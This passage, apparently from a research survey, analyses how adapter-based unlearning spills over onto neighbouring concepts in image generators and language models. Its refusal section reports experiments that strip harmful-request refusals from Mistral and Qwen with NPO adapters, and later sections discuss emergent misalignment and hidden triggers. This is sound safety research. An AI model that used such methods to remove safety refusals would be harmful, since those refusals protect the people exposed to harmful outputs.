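| Tench (a fish) | 0.259 | 0.255 | −0.004 |

These differences are small: the largest is a fall of 15 per cent, and the tench's is under 2 per cent. It's hard to say how much visible damage a fall of 0.037 represents, because Wójcik and colleagues give no score for pictures that don't match their prompts at all. They also give no estimate of random variation. All ten differences have the same sign, but this is weaker evidence than it seems if one hypernetwork erased all ten objects at once, as the set-up suggests. The pictures are more persuasive than the scores, though they cover only a few examples.

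Bui and colleagues found a similar effect with ordinary fine-tuning. They tried seven replacements for one object in each of five groups. A synonym did the least damage but often left the target in place. For example, "waste collection vehicle" still produces a garbage truck. Unrelated objects did about as much damage as the empty prompt. In every group, the best replacement was a closely related object that is not a synonym, such as another spaniel for the English springer. Since the replacement matters with and without an adapter, its effect seems to come from the training objective.

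A more distant replacement sometimes works better than the closest one. Wójcik and colleagues ran a harder test with five groups of similar objects, erasing two members of each group and keeping three. They first replaced the two erased kinds of cat with "cat", but the suppression spread to every breed they tested, so they switched to "animal". After unlearning, the classifier recognised 83.3 per cent of the pictures of kept objects, compared with 86.6 per cent for the base model.

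That average includes some severe losses. After the system erased golden and labrador retrievers, accuracy on the Chesapeake Bay retriever was 16 per cent, compared with 93 for the base model. Accuracy fell from 95 to 47 per cent on the Egyptian cat and from 93 to 51 on the rugby ball. On the German shepherd it was 100, compared with 78 for the base model. An adapter close to zero should reproduce the base model's score, so this gain probably reflects a difference in testing, as Wójcik and colleagues took the base figures from another team's paper. Such differences make small changes hard to interpret, but they are unlikely to explain the large drop on the Chesapeake Bay retriever.

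Wójcik and colleagues also varied the rank of the generated adapters while erasing ten objects.

| Rank | Accuracy on the erased objects (%) | CLIP score on everyday captions (× 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 30.61 |
| 3 | 8 | 30.62 |
| 6 | 5 | 30.62 |
| 9 | 4 | 30.62 |
| 12 | 5 | 30.61 |

Neither column shows a trend, so rank 1 is enough to suppress these objects. The table provides little evidence about spillover because it has no results for neighbouring concepts. Wójcik and colleagues note that the score on everyday captions also did not reflect the effect of the replacement, so a constant score across ranks could hide similar damage.

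### Colours, materials and subclasses

Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, tested combinations of objects and attributes. They combined 79 everyday objects with three sizes, three colours and three materials, and any of the three attributes could be left out. This gives 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 prompts per object, such as "a small red wooden car", and 5,056 in total. They generated four pictures for each prompt with each of six erasers, two of which (MACE and SPM) use adapters.

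In one of Saha and colleagues' examples, erasing "red car" turned a red bus white, though the bus should have been unaffected. When they erased "blue couch" with MACE, SPM and two other methods, the model failed to draw a blue chair each time. Among all the prompts to preserve, accuracy was lowest on those closest to the target, whether closeness was measured by the similarity of the prompts' embeddings or by the number of attributes that differed.

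They also found that attributes leak from the erased object to others. They prompted the model for two objects and gave an attribute only to the erased one, as in "a blue couch and a potted plant". After they erased the couch, the plant often turned blue. The table shows how often CLIP recognised each kind of content.

| Eraser | Adapter? | Erased concept and its variants (%) | Prompts to preserve (%) | Attribute on the other object (%) |
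|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 92.7 | 92.2 | 35.0 |
| UCE | no | 30.0 | 66.9 | 52.1 |
| RECE | no | 23.1 | 57.6 | 57.3 |
| AdvUnlearn | no | 24.7 | 54.9 | 60.0 |
| ESD | no | 32.8 | 53.9 | 60.9 |
| MACE | yes | 28.7 | 55.5 | 58.9 |
| SPM | yes, one-dimensional | 34.4 | 53.3 | 61.1 |

The two adapter methods, SPM and MACE, did not consistently do better or worse than the others. SPM did slightly worse than ESD on all three measures, but the gaps on preservation and leakage are under one point, smaller than the spread that Saha and colleagues report for each figure. MACE was in the middle, and UCE, which edits the attention weights with an exact formula, caused the least spillover.

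All six methods lost between 25 and 39 points on the prompts to preserve. This is hard to reconcile with Bui and colleagues' finding that most distant objects hardly change. The longer prompts may be more fragile, although the base model handled them well. Saha and colleagues say their study leaves out erasers based on fine-tuning, but ESD is one, so the ESD row needs some caution.

Attribute leakage differs from the spillover that the theory covers, because a potted plant has little in common with a couch. The likely cause is that the word "blue" remains in the prompt after its object has been erased from the model. Saha and colleagues' attention maps for "a wooden bench and a bird" fit this explanation, since attention to "wooden" moved from the bench to the bird once they had erased the bench. The base model already coloured the wrong object 35 per cent of the time. A useful control would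 be to measure how often the base model turns the plant blue when "blue" has no object of its own in the prompt.

Erasure damaged neighbouring concepts but often left subclasses of the target intact. After erasing "vehicle", Saha and colleagues prompted the models for cars, bicycles and their variants. CLIP still recognised a vehicle in 95 per cent of the pictures with SPM and 92 per cent with MACE, almost the same as the 96 per cent without unlearning. Both methods suppressed kitchen items more strongly, but CLIP still recognised one in 66 per cent of the pictures with SPM and 59 per cent with MACE. A car is a vehicle and a red bus is not a red car, so both outcomes are the reverse of what the concepts' meanings imply. They make more sense if the eraser responds to similar activations, since "red bus" shares a word with "red car" while "bicycle" shares none with "vehicle".

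Saha and colleagues suppressed an object more thoroughly by erasing its 63 attribute combinations one after another than all at once. They report only the effect on the target, so any damage to neighbouring objects is unknown.

### A limit set by overlap

If related concepts share activations, some damage may be unavoidable whatever the eraser. Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026), in *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, try to prove this. They take the activation for each prompt at one cross-attention layer and one denoising step, averaged over the picture. The region R_c contains the activations of all prompts whose pictures show concept c, and R_c⁺ is the same region with a margin around it. Their entanglement coefficient is the share of the target's region that other concepts also occupy:

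$$\kappa_c = \frac{\mathrm{vol}\big(R_c^{+}\cap\bigcup_{c'\neq c}R_{c'}^{+}\big)}{\mathrm{vol}\big(R_c^{+}\big)}$$

Suppose that after unlearning no prompt produces the target with a probability above ε. Let γ be the average distance that activations move on prompts for all other concepts. The theorem states that

$$\gamma \ge \kappa_c\,\frac{1-\varepsilon}{L}$$

If κ is above zero, an eraser therefore cannot remove the target completely and leave all other activations in place.

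The proof assumes that moving an activation by one unit changes the probability of a concept by at most L. For a prompt that used to produce the target, unlearning must lower the target's probability by at least 1 − ε, so the activation must move by at least (1 − ε)/L. Wang and colleagues also assume that every activation in the target's region moves by some minimum distance, and they extend this to the margin around the region. Activations in the overlap then move at least that far, even when they belong to a donkey and not a horse. Finally, they assume that at least a share κ of the prompts for other concepts falls in the overlap. Multiplying κ by the minimum distance gives the bound.

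The last assumption is strong. Wang and colleagues estimate κ at 0.89 for dogs, with five overlapping neighbours such as puppy and husky. Their vocabulary has 64 concepts besides dog. If only those five overlap with it and each concept has equally many prompts, at most 5/64 of the prompts, or 8 per cent, can fall in the overlap, well below 89 per cent. The bound is more plausible if γ covers only the neighbours.

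In their measurements for horses, an L of 0.174 was enough for all of the hundreds of prompt pairs tested. With κ at 0.81 and ε at 0.075, that puts the bound at about 4.3. When STEREO, an aggressive fine-tuning method, erased horses, activations moved by about 9 on prompts for neighbours but only 2.1 on prompts for castles and cars. This isn't a strict test of the bound, because they measured L only within the base model, while the proof compares the base model with the erased one.

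The extension to the margin matters most for adapters, because it would be hard for a fixed adapter that reads the activation at this layer to treat two nearly identical activations differently. The theorem does not involve rank, so if its assumptions hold, a higher rank would not help. But a gate that reads the prompt could switch the eraser on for "horse" and off for "donkey", however close their activations are.

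To estimate κ, Wang and colleagues run 50 prompts per concept and count how many of the target's activations lie close to one of a neighbour's. "Close" means within the typical distance between two of the target's own activations. The values depend on where they measure. The castle's κ is 0.27 halfway through denoising but 0.77 at an earlier step. They therefore rely on the ranking of concepts, which is more stable.

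They then tested 13 erasers on dogs, bears, horses, cats and castles. Their main measure, neighbour preservation, is the share of a neighbour's pictures that the classifier still recognises, relative to the base model. On average across these targets, no eraser removed more than 90 per cent of the target's pictures while preserving more than 80 per cent of the neighbours'. To check that the pattern did not depend on the castle alone, they ran four of the erasers on five more targets.

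| Target | κ (estimate) | EDiff (%) | ESD (%) | SalUn (%) | STEREO (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snake | 0.37 | 81.2 | 81.3 | 72.4 | 25.1 | 65.0 |
| Fish | 0.52 | 78.0 | 79.2 | 67.5 | 23.2 | 62.0 |
| Tree | 0.63 | 75.1 | 82.4 | 62.7 | 26.6 | 61.7 |
| Butterfly | 0.66 | 74.7 | 78.1 | 73.1 | 19.2 | 61.3 |
| Car | 0.83 | 78.7 | 73.8 | 66.8 | 16.0 | 58.8 |

Average neighbour preservation falls with each increase in κ, from 65.0 per cent for the snake to 58.8 per cent for the car. But there are only five targets, and the middle three differ by less than a point. The pattern is weaker within single methods, with rank correlations of −0.2 for SalUn, −0.4 for EDiff and −0.7 for both ESD and STEREO, where −1 would mean a fall at every step. The measurements are also noisy. The classifier recognised the intended object in only 31 per cent of the base model's pictures of the snake's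 neighbours and some unrelated objects.

Unequal suppression may hide part of the effect. ESD removed the snake from 98 per cent of its pictures but the car from only 61 per cent, and EDiff shows a similar gap. If both had suppressed cars as thoroughly as snakes, they would probably have preserved fewer pictures of the car's neighbours. Even so, preservation in this table depends far more on the eraser than on the target. ESD preserved 74 to 82 per cent of the neighbours' pictures, and STEREO preserved 16 to 27 per cent.

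The overlap does not have to come from the text encoder, the part of the generator that processes the prompt. Wang and colleagues found no measurable overlap in the text encoder of FLUX, a newer generator, for any of the first five targets. ESD still cut neighbour preservation in FLUX to between 36 and 41 per cent for dogs, cats and castles, while preservation of unrelated objects stayed above 95 per cent.

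None of the 13 erasers is a standard low-rank adapter. The closest is CPE, which trains small gates of rank 16 in the attention layers. On the first five targets, it removed 99.6 per cent of pictures of the target and preserved 71.9 per cent of pictures of neighbouring objects and 99.6 per cent of pictures of unrelated objects. TRUST, which fine-tunes selected parts of the model's own weights, had similar results, with 94.2, 76.4 and 98.0 per cent on the same three measures.

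## Tests of conduct: refusals and trained traits

An adapter can also target behaviour, such as a chat model's refusal of harmful requests. If unlearning spills over mainly into similar behaviour, suppressing refusals in one subject area should leave most refusals in other areas intact.

### Refusals inside and outside the target domain

Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026), in *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment in LLMs*, measured this in two open models with about seven billion parameters each, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. They used NPO to suppress refusals either in cybersecurity or in a broader category of harmful requests that they call "safety". They changed Mistral only through low-rank adapters. The table shows how often Mistral then refused in seven domains.

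| Refusals (%) | Base model | Cybersecurity adapter | Safety adapter | Safety adapter with retain examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 67.0 | 6.0 | 10.0 | 69.5 |
| Safety | 94.0 | 64.0 | 36.6 | 40.9 |
| Bias | 96.5 | 94.5 | 39.5 | 56.5 |
| Toxicity | 100.0 | 99.0 | 96.5 | 94.0 |
| Medical and legal | 45.8 | 39.6 | 16.7 | 26.0 |
| Privacy | 28.0 | 28.0 | 9.5 | 18.0 |
| Sensitive content | 22.8 | 23.7 | 16.7 | 33.3 |
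| *MMLU accuracy (%)* | 59.1 | 59.4 | 58.0 | 58.2 |

The safety adapter suppressed refusals about as strongly in several other domains as in its own. It removed 61 per cent of the base model's refusals in safety, 59 per cent in bias, 66 per cent in privacy and 85 per cent in cybersecurity. The cybersecurity adapter removed 91 per cent of refusals in its own domain, but only 32 per cent in safety and 2 per cent in bias. The safety adapter's wider effect therefore doesn't come from suppressing its target more strongly.

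MMLU scores did not reveal this spillover, just as they did not reveal the effect on neighbouring facts described in an earlier section. The safety adapter lowered the score by about one point, but Mushtaq and colleagues kept only models that had lost less than 3 per cent on five MMLU subjects, which largely ensured a small drop.

In Qwen, the cybersecurity adapter cut refusals from 93 to 10 per cent in cybersecurity but only from 98 to 91 per cent in safety. Mushtaq and colleagues changed all the weights to target Qwen's safety refusals, because an adapter did not suppress them well enough. Refusals then fell from 98 to 18 per cent in safety, from 93 to 13 per cent in cybersecurity and from 100 to 62 per cent in bias. Wide spillover therefore doesn't require a low rank. The adapters in this experiment also had ranks of at least 128, much higher than most of those in earlier sections.

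The second factor in the kernel formula compares how two prompts' outputs depend on a layer, and it suggests why the effects of unlearning might spread further for refusals than for facts. Forgetting a fact lowers the probability of one answer, and a neighbouring question usually has a different answer. Refusals begin with much the same words whether the request concerns malware or medicine, so the second factor could be large even for quite different prompts. Mushtaq and colleagues also cite Arditi and colleagues, who found that a single direction in the activations can control refusals across many kinds of request. But the prompts must still matter, because the cybersecurity adapter did not damage refusals in bias.

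These tests measure refusals, and a model that refuses less often has not necessarily become malicious. Some domains are also narrower than their names suggest, since the bias questions cover only religion and the toxicity prompts cover only women.

### What retain examples restored

Mushtaq and colleagues then added retain examples from the affected domains, along with ordinary harmless instructions. This brought Mistral's cybersecurity refusals back to 69.5 per cent, slightly above the base model's level. It restored only 17 of the 57 points lost in bias, about 9 of the 29 lost in the medical and legal domain, and nearly half of those lost in privacy. Suppression of the target weakened only slightly. These are the best results from three mixtures of forget and retain examples.

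A comparison adapter, trained by ordinary fine-tuning instead of NPO, restored far more of the bias refusals with the same kind of retain examples. It refused 28 per cent of safety requests and 96 per cent of bias questions, so an adapter can suppress refusals in one domain while leaving them almost unchanged in another. The failure to restore bias refusals under NPO is probably due more to the training objective than to the adapter's capacity. But the comparison adapter also showed spillover in the opposite direction, refusing 99 per cent of cybersecurity requests, compared with 67 per cent for the base model.

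All the domains in this test were also in the retain set, so the results don't show how a domain outside it would fare.

### Does overlap at layer 5 predict the spread?

Mushtaq and colleagues also looked for a warning sign in the unmodified Mistral model. For each domain, they used 200 prompts to compute the main direction along which layer 5 activations varied, then compared it with the activations for the other domains. The cybersecurity direction was most similar to the activations for safety prompts. The safety direction overlapped with all the other domains. These similarities broadly match the pattern of the damage, and they describe the match as a notable correlation.

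With only two targets, this is very weak evidence. Even if overlap had no influence, the target with the broader overlap would have an even chance of also having the wider effect. The comparisons with six other domains for each target all share one direction and one training run, and Mushtaq and colleagues report no correlation coefficient. Toxicity also doesn't fit well, since its refusals barely fell despite the overlap with safety. The safety category covers a wider range of requests, which could explain both its broader overlap and its wider effect.

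Research on adapters that add a trait gives mixed support. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) trained adapters on harmful advice or insecure code and tested them on other prompts. They measured how much of each test prompt's activation before training lay along the main directions of the training prompts' activations. This overlap predicted how closely the later shift in the test prompt's activation resembled the shifts on the training prompts. At layer 32 of 64, using the last token of each prompt, a fitted curve explained 84 per cent of the variation, compared with 3 per cent for random directions. At the final layer, it explained only 26 per cent.

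That result concerns activations. In the tests of conduct, the test prompts' activations before training explained 20 to 50 per cent of the variation in how well-behaved the answers were after training.

Predicting which training set will spread furthest seems harder. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports a geometric score, computed on the untouched model, that should have ranked training sets by how much broad misbehaviour they cause, but it did not rank the two most damaging sets above the harmless comparison set. Comparing the safety and cybersecurity adapters requires the same kind of prediction, so layer 5 overlap needs testing on many more targets before anyone relies on it.

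### Other side effects on conduct

Unlearning a piece of knowledge can also damage refusals. In *Revocable Learned State via Process Sidecars* (2026), gradient ascent made a memorised secret harder to extract but destroyed refusals that came from safety training, even though the loss included a term for preserving safety. NPO did less damage, but on average it still moved the model further from a reference model with only the safety training.

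The target of the training can change conduct in more specific ways. Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Forgetting*, unlearned hazardous knowledge by pushing activations on forget texts towards a chosen vector, as RMU does. They compared a random vector with one that separates true answers from false ones. On Zephyr-7B the two gave these results:

| Model | Hazardous questions correct (%) | MMLU (%) | TruthfulQA (%) |
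|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 54.4 | 58.4 | 55.0 |
| Random vector | 25.6 | 55.9 | 55.9 |
| Truth vector | 28.2 | 54.9 | 62.3 |

TruthfulQA tests whether a model avoids common falsehoods. The two vectors gave similar forget and MMLU scores, but only the truth vector changed truthfulness much. A vector pointing from negative towards positive sentiment reduced the share of negative film reviews that the model labelled correctly from 82.5 to 43.9 per cent, while a random vector reduced it to 77.1 per cent.

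Dang and colleagues chose these vectors to produce side effects, so the results show what can happen more than what usually happens. The results also concern unlearning in general, not adapters specifically. Still, they extend the finding about replacements in image generators, showing that what a model learns to do in place of the target can affect its behaviour on unrelated prompts.

### Why narrow training generalises

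Most research on how trained conduct spreads concerns emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of harmful answers starts to misbehave on unrelated questions. For example, a model trained to write code with hidden security flaws may suggest self-harm in answer to an everyday question. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that even a single rank-one adapter can produce the effect. These adapters add a trait, so they are only indirect evidence about suppressing one.

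Soligo, Turner and colleagues asked in 2026 why such a model doesn't learn to give bad advice only in the training domain. According to *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025), they found the general solution easier to learn on two measures. It needs a smaller update to the weights, measured by the norm (overall length), and it is more stable. They could suppress the broad misbehaviour by penalising departures from the original model, but the misbehaviour returned after a little more training without the penalty.

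The rank-one example from the theory section illustrates the first measure, because the row that spared the neighbour had to be longer than the one that didn't. If the neighbour's cosine with the target is ρ, it must be longer by a factor of at least

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-\rho^2}}$$

At a cosine of 0.9, for example, the factor is 2.3. Training starts from an adapter that does nothing and moves in small steps, so it tends to reach the shorter row first unless the loss penalises the effect on the neighbour. The longer row is also more fragile in that, at this cosine, a random disturbance equal to 10 per cent of its length changes the output 2.3 times as much as the same proportional disturbance to the shorter row.

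This algebra holds for either sign of the correction, so a narrow suppressing adapter should also need a larger update than a broad one. But the difference in update size may vary a lot between targets. Refusing less often is a simple general habit that would lower the loss on cybersecurity refusals. No equally obvious general habit would make a model forget one novelist's birthplace, except perhaps declining to answer or answering wrongly. The experiments by Soligo and colleagues therefore seem most relevant to refusals and least relevant to single facts. A direct test would train narrow and broad suppressing adapters to the same level of suppression and compare their norms.

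Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues looked for a narrower solution by varying the learning rate schedule while training an adapter on risky financial advice. They searched for pairs of runs in which one fitted the training data better and still behaved better elsewhere. The largest advantage was 16 to 17 points out of 100 on 24 questions, but it shrank to about 2 points on 320 questions about harmful behaviour, so the larger gap was probably noise. This is consistent with the idea that training finds the general solution by default, but it doesn't show that narrow solutions are rare, because all the runs used the same data and the loss didn't reward narrowness.

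Penalties that keep a model close to its original behaviour can also block the intended change. In Kaczér and colleagues' comparison, a KL penalty stopped the broad misbehaviour but also prevented the model from learning the narrow trait. They computed the penalty on the same examples that taught the trait, so it opposed the trait directly. A penalty computed on other prompts, as most retain terms in unlearning are, would oppose the trait less directly.

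The effect may be less reliable than these explanations assume. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes broad misbehaviour as highly sensitive to minor features of the training data. A few well-behaved examples seemed to reverse it almost at once, but mostly because of differences in answer length. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* says the explanation for the broad generalisation is contested, and cites evidence that scores change substantially with the choice of judge and threshold. The same concern applies to refusal rates, though they may be somewhat easier to judge.

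### Inoculation adapters

An adapter can also be used to keep a model from learning an unwanted trait. In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) first train an adapter on the unwanted trait alone. They then attach it, freeze it, and train a second adapter on data that show both a wanted trait and the unwanted one. Finally, they remove the first adapter and keep the second. Because the model already shows the unwanted trait during the second stage, training pushes the second adapter less strongly towards it.

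The idea comes from *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), which uses an instruction to misbehave instead of an adapter and removes the instruction after training. Prompting only works well if the model can already show the trait and will do so when asked. Riché and colleagues tested a trait the model couldn't already show by training it on French text written in a letter-shifting cipher. They wanted the model to answer in French but not in the cipher. With an inoculation adapter, the model learned to answer in French without reliably learning the cipher, although it never saw an ordinary French word during training. Prompting did not stop the model from learning the cipher.

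Across nine set-ups and five model families, the basic inoculation adapter suppressed the unwanted trait more strongly on average than prompting did. The size of the gain is uncertain because the confidence intervals are wide. Riché and colleagues designed three of the set-ups to be hard for prompting, which favours the adapter. In four others, they used the best of three prompts but did not choose among several adapters, which favours prompting.

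Inoculation with an adapter also left fewer hidden triggers. After inoculation prompting, even an instruction not to be malicious could bring the unwanted behaviour back, because the instruction resembled the training prompt. Riché and colleagues found no new triggers of this kind with the basic adapter in the three set-ups they examined. Direct requests for the unwanted trait could still elicit it.

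Wanted traits also weakened, and the basic adapter retained less of the wanted trait on average than prompting did. Riché and colleagues suggest that whatever the second adapter still learns of the unwanted trait depends on the first adapter and stops working once the first is removed. The same could happen to the wanted trait. If the first adapter shifts an activation from x to x + s, the second learns to produce the correction BA(x + s). Once the first is removed, the second produces only BAx, so the model loses BAs, whichever trait that part contributed to.

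Riché and colleagues also replaced the first adapter with each of two other frozen adapters. A random adapter with weights of the same overall size had almost no effect. An adapter carrying an unrelated trait, such as writing in capitals, reduced both the wanted and the unwanted trait in several set-ups, but it suppressed the unwanted trait much less than the matching adapter. The random adapter is not a perfect control for the shift s, because weights of equal size can move the activations by different amounts.

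Adding gates reduced the loss of wanted traits. The gates learn how strongly to apply the frozen adapter to each token. One gated version retained about as much of the wanted trait as ordinary training did, but it suppressed the unwanted trait less and left more hidden triggers than the basic adapter did.

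## Comparisons of adapters with full fine-tuning and of one rank with another

Toufikuzzaman and colleagues argue that a low rank keeps the model from drifting. But their method, BLADE, also repairs performance on the retain set before each forgetting step, adjusts the balance between forgetting and retention during training, and limits the forgetting loss on each token. Good results from BLADE would therefore not show that the low rank was responsible.

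The ELM adapter ruined the model's general knowledge when it was trained without a retain term, so training only a few weights can change unrelated answers. A low rank might still reduce the damage, since full fine-tuning without a retain term could be worse. Testing this requires comparing runs that differ in rank and little else.

### When an adapter learns as well as full fine-tuning

Schulman ran such comparisons for ordinary learning and searched for the best learning rate, which sets the size of the training steps, at each rank. To match full fine-tuning, adapters needed enough capacity for the data and had to cover all the layers, especially the feed-forward layers, which hold most of the weights. They also needed a learning rate about ten times higher. According to Thinking Machines' *lora primer*, a guide to training adapters, people often mistakenly keep the learning rate they used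 for full fine-tuning. In an unlearning test, an adapter trained that way would probably hardly change the model, so it would suppress the target weakly and look safe because it did little damage elsewhere.

An adapter's storage capacity is unlikely to limit unlearning. Schulman counts about 3 million entries in a rank-1 adapter on every matrix of Llama-3.1-8B and cites an estimate that networks can store 2 bits per parameter, which gives about 6 million bits. The largest data set that Liu and colleagues used for LUNE has 13,000 examples, and their sample answers are single short sentences. Even at 100 bits each, the examples would need only 1.3 million bits. A higher rank could still help an adapter distinguish the target from its neighbours, because that depends on the input directions it can respond to rather than on its capacity.

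### LUNE and full fine-tuning

Liu and colleagues compared LUNE, which trains adapters only on wrong answers, with full fine-tuning. They used four datasets: invented family relations (EDU-RELAT), real-world facts (RWKU), privacy-sensitive facts (KnowUnDo) and invented authors (TOFU). They also tested two versions of an earlier method by Yao and colleagues that also uses only wrong answers, one training all the weights and the other training adapters. The first number in each cell of the table is the percentage of target prompts on which the model no longer gave the unwanted answer. The second is its performance on a general test set, as a percentage of the original model's.

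| Data set | Full fine-tuning | LUNE | Yao's method, all weights | Yao's method, adapters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDU-RELAT | 88.7 / 90.2 | 91.2 / 95.1 | 91.6 / 92.2 | 89.3 / 91.1 |
| RWKU | 85.1 / 89.4 | 88.5 / 93.7 | 85.0 / 89.5 | 83.7 / 88.6 |
| KnowUnDo | 89.0 / 91.5 | 91.8 / 95.6 | 88.9 / 93.1 | 87.4 / 92.0 |
| TOFU | 86.4 / 89.9 | 89.0 / 94.4 | 85.7 / 91.2 | 84.2 / 90.3 |

LUNE did better than full fine-tuning on both measures in every data set. But Liu and colleagues give a learning rate only for LUNE. If they also used that rate for full fine-tuning, it was about ten times too high by Schulman's ratio, which could explain why full fine-tuning did more damage.

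Yao's method gives the opposite result. On all four data sets, it suppressed slightly less and kept slightly less general performance with adapters than without them. Liu and colleagues say they kept the other settings the same, so the adapters' learning rate may have been too low. That could explain the weaker suppression but not the lower general performance. Yao's method scored about one point lower on general performance with adapters than without them, while LUNE scored 3.6 to 5.1 points higher than Yao's method with adapters. Liu and colleagues attribute LUNE's lead to its choice of layers, rank search, early stopping and more varied wrong answers. Since both adapter methods used the same procedure for choosing the rank, the lead probably comes from the other three.

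Liu and colleagues also trained LUNE at ranks 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. Suppression and general performance both improved up to about rank 16 and then levelled off. This is evidence against the view that a lower rank protects unrelated knowledge, but the size of the training steps may also have changed with rank. Schulman shows that dividing α by r makes the first training step equally large, on average, at every rank. Liu and colleagues set α equal to r, which cancels the division. If they kept this rule and the same learning rate throughout, the first step at rank 16 was about eight times as large as at rank 2. The lower-rank adapters may therefore have learned more slowly, although that wouldn't explain why general performance also improved with rank.

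*Recover-to-Forget* (2025), by the same five researchers, reports a less favourable result for higher ranks. Suppression rose on all four data sets between ranks 2 and 16, but general performance also fell more sharply on RWKU. The method uses adapters to estimate how full fine-tuning would change the model, so a higher rank improves that estimate rather than giving a finished adapter more capacity.

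LUNE's general test set, like MMLU, would miss most of the spillover near the target, and Liu and colleagues do not claim that the result extends to broader tests. LUNE's training data make such spillover more likely because they include wrong answers for the "semantic neighbors" of each target fact. If these are related facts and not just rewordings, LUNE directly trains the model to get them wrong. UnHype's results at different ranks also do not show spillover near the target, because they include no neighbouring concepts.

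### A dense adapter and its low-rank version

*Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* describes a closer comparison. Its main method, UUE, is the reversible full-matrix adapter from the first section, and UUE-L limits the change in that matrix to rank 16 or 32. Both push the activations on forget texts towards the same targets, which are the opposites of activations that would make the original answers more likely. Both use null-space projection, which removes the retain set's main directions from the adapter's input. UUE calculates its update with an exact formula, while UUE-L finds one by gradient descent, so the two methods differ in optimisation as well as rank.

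For WMDP, the table gives accuracy on hazardous questions and on MMLU, and for TOFU it gives overlap with the wording of the reference answers. All figures are percentages.

| Test and model | Target: original | UUE | UUE-L | Retained: original | UUE | UUE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP, Phi-1.5B | 43.3 | 34.4 | 35.5 | 43.9 | 41.6 | 41.3 |
| WMDP, Zephyr-7B | 54.5 | 35.4 | 34.5 | 60.8 | 48.7 | 49.3 |
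| TOFU 1%, Phi-1.5B | 95.3 | 31.8 | 39.9 | 92.9 | 92.3 | 92.4 |
| TOFU 1%, LLaMA-2-7B | 95.2 | 45.6 | 44.9 | 98.2 | 91.1 | 92.2 |
| TOFU 5%, Phi-1.5B | 93.0 | 39.7 | 44.3 | 92.9 | 91.2 | 91.3 |
| TOFU 5%, LLaMA-2-7B | 97.3 | 48.2 | 50.3 | 98.2 | 88.9 | 88.4 |

Neither UUE nor UUE-L has a consistent advantage. Each did better on both suppression and retention in two of the six tests. In the other two, UUE suppressed more and UUE-L retained about 0.1 points more. Stronger suppression is not always better on TOFU. A Phi-1.5B model that had never seen the 1 per cent of authors to be forgotten scored 43.8 on questions about them, so UUE, which scored 31.8, suppressed more than the task required.

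The MMLU score in these tests focuses on subjects similar to biosecurity and cybersecurity, so it measures damage to related subjects better than the usual average does. Zephyr-7B lost about 12 points on it with both the low-rank version and the full-rank matrix.

The shared projection may hide part of the effect of rank, because it protects performance on the retain set in both versions. Removing it substantially reduced that performance in both, so the projection seems to matter more than the rank.

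The low rank saves storage but little time. With d = 4096 and rank 32, UUE-L trains 1/64 as many parameters per layer as UUE. But calculating the update takes only 5.5 per cent of UUE's running time. Most of the rest is spent finding the projection and the target activations, which UUE-L also requires.

### Damage to neighbouring facts

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) introduced UNLINK-VL in *Does Forgetting Transfer Across Modalities?*, a study separate from LUNE. The benchmark, for models that handle text and images, covers 250 targets, such as well-known people and landmarks, and 500 related "neighbours" that the model should still know about. The researchers trained Qwen3-VL-8B with four objectives, apparently without a retain term, using either full fine-tuning or rank-32 adapters. The original model correctly answered 85.1 per cent of the text questions about the targets and 82.3 per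 cent of those about the neighbours. The table shows how many percentage points each score fell after training on text.

| Objective | Full: target | Full: neighbours | Adapter: target | Adapter: neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 30.0 | 19.1 | 17.9 | 10.9 |
| Preference for false statements | 26.2 | 10.7 | 16.6 | 5.2 |
| NPO | 35.3 | 14.9 | 23.1 | 8.5 |
| Refusal ("I don't know") | 32.2 | 12.2 | 21.3 | 6.9 |

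The adapters did less damage to neighbours than full fine-tuning under all four objectives, but they also suppressed the targets much less. Dividing the neighbours' loss by the target's only partly corrects for this. The ratio ranges from 0.38 to 0.64 for full fine-tuning and from 0.31 to 0.61 for adapters, and it is lower for adapters under each objective.

That difference could arise without any benefit from low rank. In the theory section's example, the neighbour received 60 per cent of the target's correction. A correction of 5 units of log-odds made the model lose the right answer for the target but not for the neighbour, and a correction of 7 units would make it lose both. The ratio therefore rises with the strength of unlearning, even when the update's direction and rank stay the same. This would explain the NPO results if the neighbours' loss grew roughly as the target's loss to the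 power of 1.3, which is only slightly faster than in proportion.

The weaker suppression may also come from the learning rate. Liu, Chen and colleagues chose one for each objective and base model, but do not say whether they chose separate ones for adapters and full fine-tuning. Their conclusion that adapters are the more conservative choice is reasonable advice for someone using their settings, but their results don't show that an adapter would do less damage than full fine-tuning if both suppressed the target equally well. The refusal experiments had a similar problem, because an adapter suppressed Qwen's safety refusals too weakly.

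When Liu, Chen and colleagues used the same rank in a 32-billion-parameter version of the model, accuracy on the targets fell by a slightly smaller proportion and accuracy on the neighbours by a slightly larger one, with differences under 3 percentage points. Keeping the rank fixed in the larger model therefore had little effect here, although the two models differ in more than width.

### Forgetting during ordinary fine-tuning

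The belief that adapters do little damage to other behaviour comes largely from research on teaching models new skills. In that research, "forgetting" means losing old abilities while learning something new, so it corresponds to spillover, not to unlearning the target. The title of a 2024 paper by Biderman and colleagues, *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, sums up the usual view. If adapters forget less only because they learn less, the advantage would disappear once they learned as much as full fine-tuning.

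*LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) reports that adapters forgot less than full fine-tuning even when they fitted the new task equally well, but forgot more at high learning rates. The extra forgetting was associated with what the paper calls intruder dimensions. Any weight matrix is a sum of pairs of input and output directions, each with a strength called a singular value. An intruder is a strong new direction nearly at right angles to all those in the original matrix. Shrinking the intruders after training reduced forgetting without reducing performance on the new task.

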